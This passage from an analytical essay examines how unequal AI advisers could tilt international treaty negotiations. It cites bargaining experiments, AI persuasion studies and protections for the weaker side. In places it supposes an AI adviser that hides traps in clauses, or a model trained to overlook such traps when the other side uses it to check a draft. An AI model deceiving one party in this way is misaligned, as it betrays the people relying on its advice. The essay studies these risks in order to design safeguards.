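The opposite danger is that the weaker side refuses good terms. Suppose the better-advised state proposes a clause from which its partner gains 10 units if it is sound but loses 30 if it is a trap, and the partner cannot tell which it is. If the chance of a trap is *p*, the clause is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*, to the partner on average, so the partner should refuse once *p* exceeds 25%.

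The refusal hurts honest negotiators too. When the chance of a trap is 30%, the partner should reject every such clause, even though seven in ten are sound. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in 1970, where buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will not pay a fair price for a good one. As a state's AI gets better at hiding traps, the state finds it harder to get anything complicated accepted, so stronger advice can prevent an agreement.

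The weaker side does not need an equally good adviser to escape this problem. Suppose 40% of the clauses are traps, and its own adviser catches half of them without wrongly rejecting any sound ones. Of every 100 clauses, 60 sound ones and 20 traps would pass. A clause that passed would have exactly a 25% chance of being a trap, so an adviser that caught slightly more than half of the traps would make the passing clauses worth accepting.

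### Did the losers notice?

Two experiments had stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each buyer's agent had a budget, and each seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale price. The paper compared losses, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones.

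Anthropic secretly ran four versions of its employee marketplace at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each of the 69 participants had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Each participant's instructions were the same in all four versions, so Anthropic could compare what different agents got for the same item.

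| Role of the weaker agent | Simulated sales | Anthropic's marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Earned 9.5% less on average | Got $2.68 less for the same item |
| Buyer | Paid about 2% more | Paid $2.45 more for the same item |

The dollar amounts are considerable relative to the marketplace's average item price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

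The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthropic makes both models, and the participants were its own employees, so this evidence is only suggestive. Participants exchanged goods only under one of the all-Opus versions, so nobody actually lost $27 on a bicycle, and people might examine a real loss more carefully. The simulated sales had no human users, so they cannot settle the question.

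Governments would examine a treaty far more closely than anyone examines the sale of a used bicycle, but they would have no version negotiated by a better adviser to compare it with. A government might therefore know that it had gained from signing without knowing how much more a better adviser could have obtained.

The simulated sales also suggest that an adviser should not always know how much its side is willing to give up. Buyers' agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the discount they won was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Some revealed their budget when asked, and the seller then raised the price towards it. A government that told its AI negotiator it would accept 100 units out of 10,000 might end up with little more than 100.

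### Persuading the people who decide

Unequal advice could also affect leaders, legislators and voters directly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI systems and several groups of people could change British participants' views on political issues in text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and the debaters included four world champions. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

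AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. When the researchers limited AI to human writing speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at telling which claims were false.

Experienced diplomats might be harder to persuade than online volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that skilled negotiators might also argue better than the people in their study. The findings are probably more relevant to public debate over ratifying a treaty than to the negotiations. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

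### What could protect the weaker side

Simple terms are the easiest protection. If each clause has a 2% chance of containing a trap, a treaty with 20 clauses has a 33% chance of containing at least one, compared with about 10% for a treaty with five. States could also reuse wording from earlier treaties, since Finke expects them to have more confidence in conditions that have worked before. Limiting the length of proposals and the speed of replies might help too, because the same limits removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. But a treaty on AI chips needs detailed rules for inspection, and a short text can leave the most dangerous loopholes open.

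A shared AI adviser could explain each clause to both sides. Forethought suggests that parties to a deal could agree in advance on a model, the exact question to put to it and the fairness tests it must pass. They would then have to negotiate the choice of model and question. *TASRA* (2023) lists AI-assisted negotiation among several open technical problems, because a mediating system must pass on useful information without overloading anyone and propose plans that both sides will consider. A single adviser would also expose both sides to the same errors, so a panel of different models, some American and some Chinese, seems safer. If any of them identified a possible trap, the negotiators could rewrite the clause.

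Giving both sides access to the same models would reduce the gap more directly. The leading state would be reluctant to hand over its best model, which might be what the treaty was meant to restrict. It could instead let foreign officials use the model in a secure room to check the draft, but they would have to trust that the model had not been trained to overlook traps in the draft. Equal access also does not guarantee equal use. In *Choose Your Agent*, some players ignored good suggestions.

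A delay between agreeing on a text and signing it would give the weaker side time to check it. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, China could wait that long and then examine the text with an AI adviser roughly as good as the one that helped write it. If the best American models are still secret, nine months would be safer. The text would have to stay fixed during the delay, or the state with the better models could use a newer one to add clauses. The delay would also give much of the effect of persuasion time to fade. Its main drawback is that the balance of power may shift before anyone signs, which would matter most if one state were about to gain a decisive lead.

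Expiry dates help the weaker side less than they seem to, because they reduce its possible gain along with its possible loss. Suppose the clause from the earlier example would last ten years, gaining the weaker side 1 unit a year if it is sound and losing it 3 a year if it is a trap. Ending it after three years reduces the possible gain to 3 units and the possible loss to 9, so the weaker side should still refuse if the chance of a trap exceeds 25%. A review after three years that renewed sound clauses and ended traps would help much more. The weaker side could then gain 10 units or lose 9, and the clause would be worth accepting up to a 53% chance of a trap. This works only if three years are enough to expose a trap, the damage is not permanent, and the stronger side cannot refuse to renew sound clauses.

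Negotiators could also hold some sessions without AI. People may overlook good trades, but their preference for swaps that look fair could protect a weaker side from a 99% to 1% split. A ban would be hard to enforce beyond the room, since delegates could prepare with AI and consult it again that evening. States might hide their use of AI to avoid worse treatment. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned about 12 pence a round less than those presented as human, even when all three players joined the agreement. The experiment did not test people with AI advisers, so diplomats who admitted to using AI might not face the same penalty. Sessions without AI would therefore be most useful for the few choices that leaders should be able to explain on their own, such as the division of gains and the right to leave.
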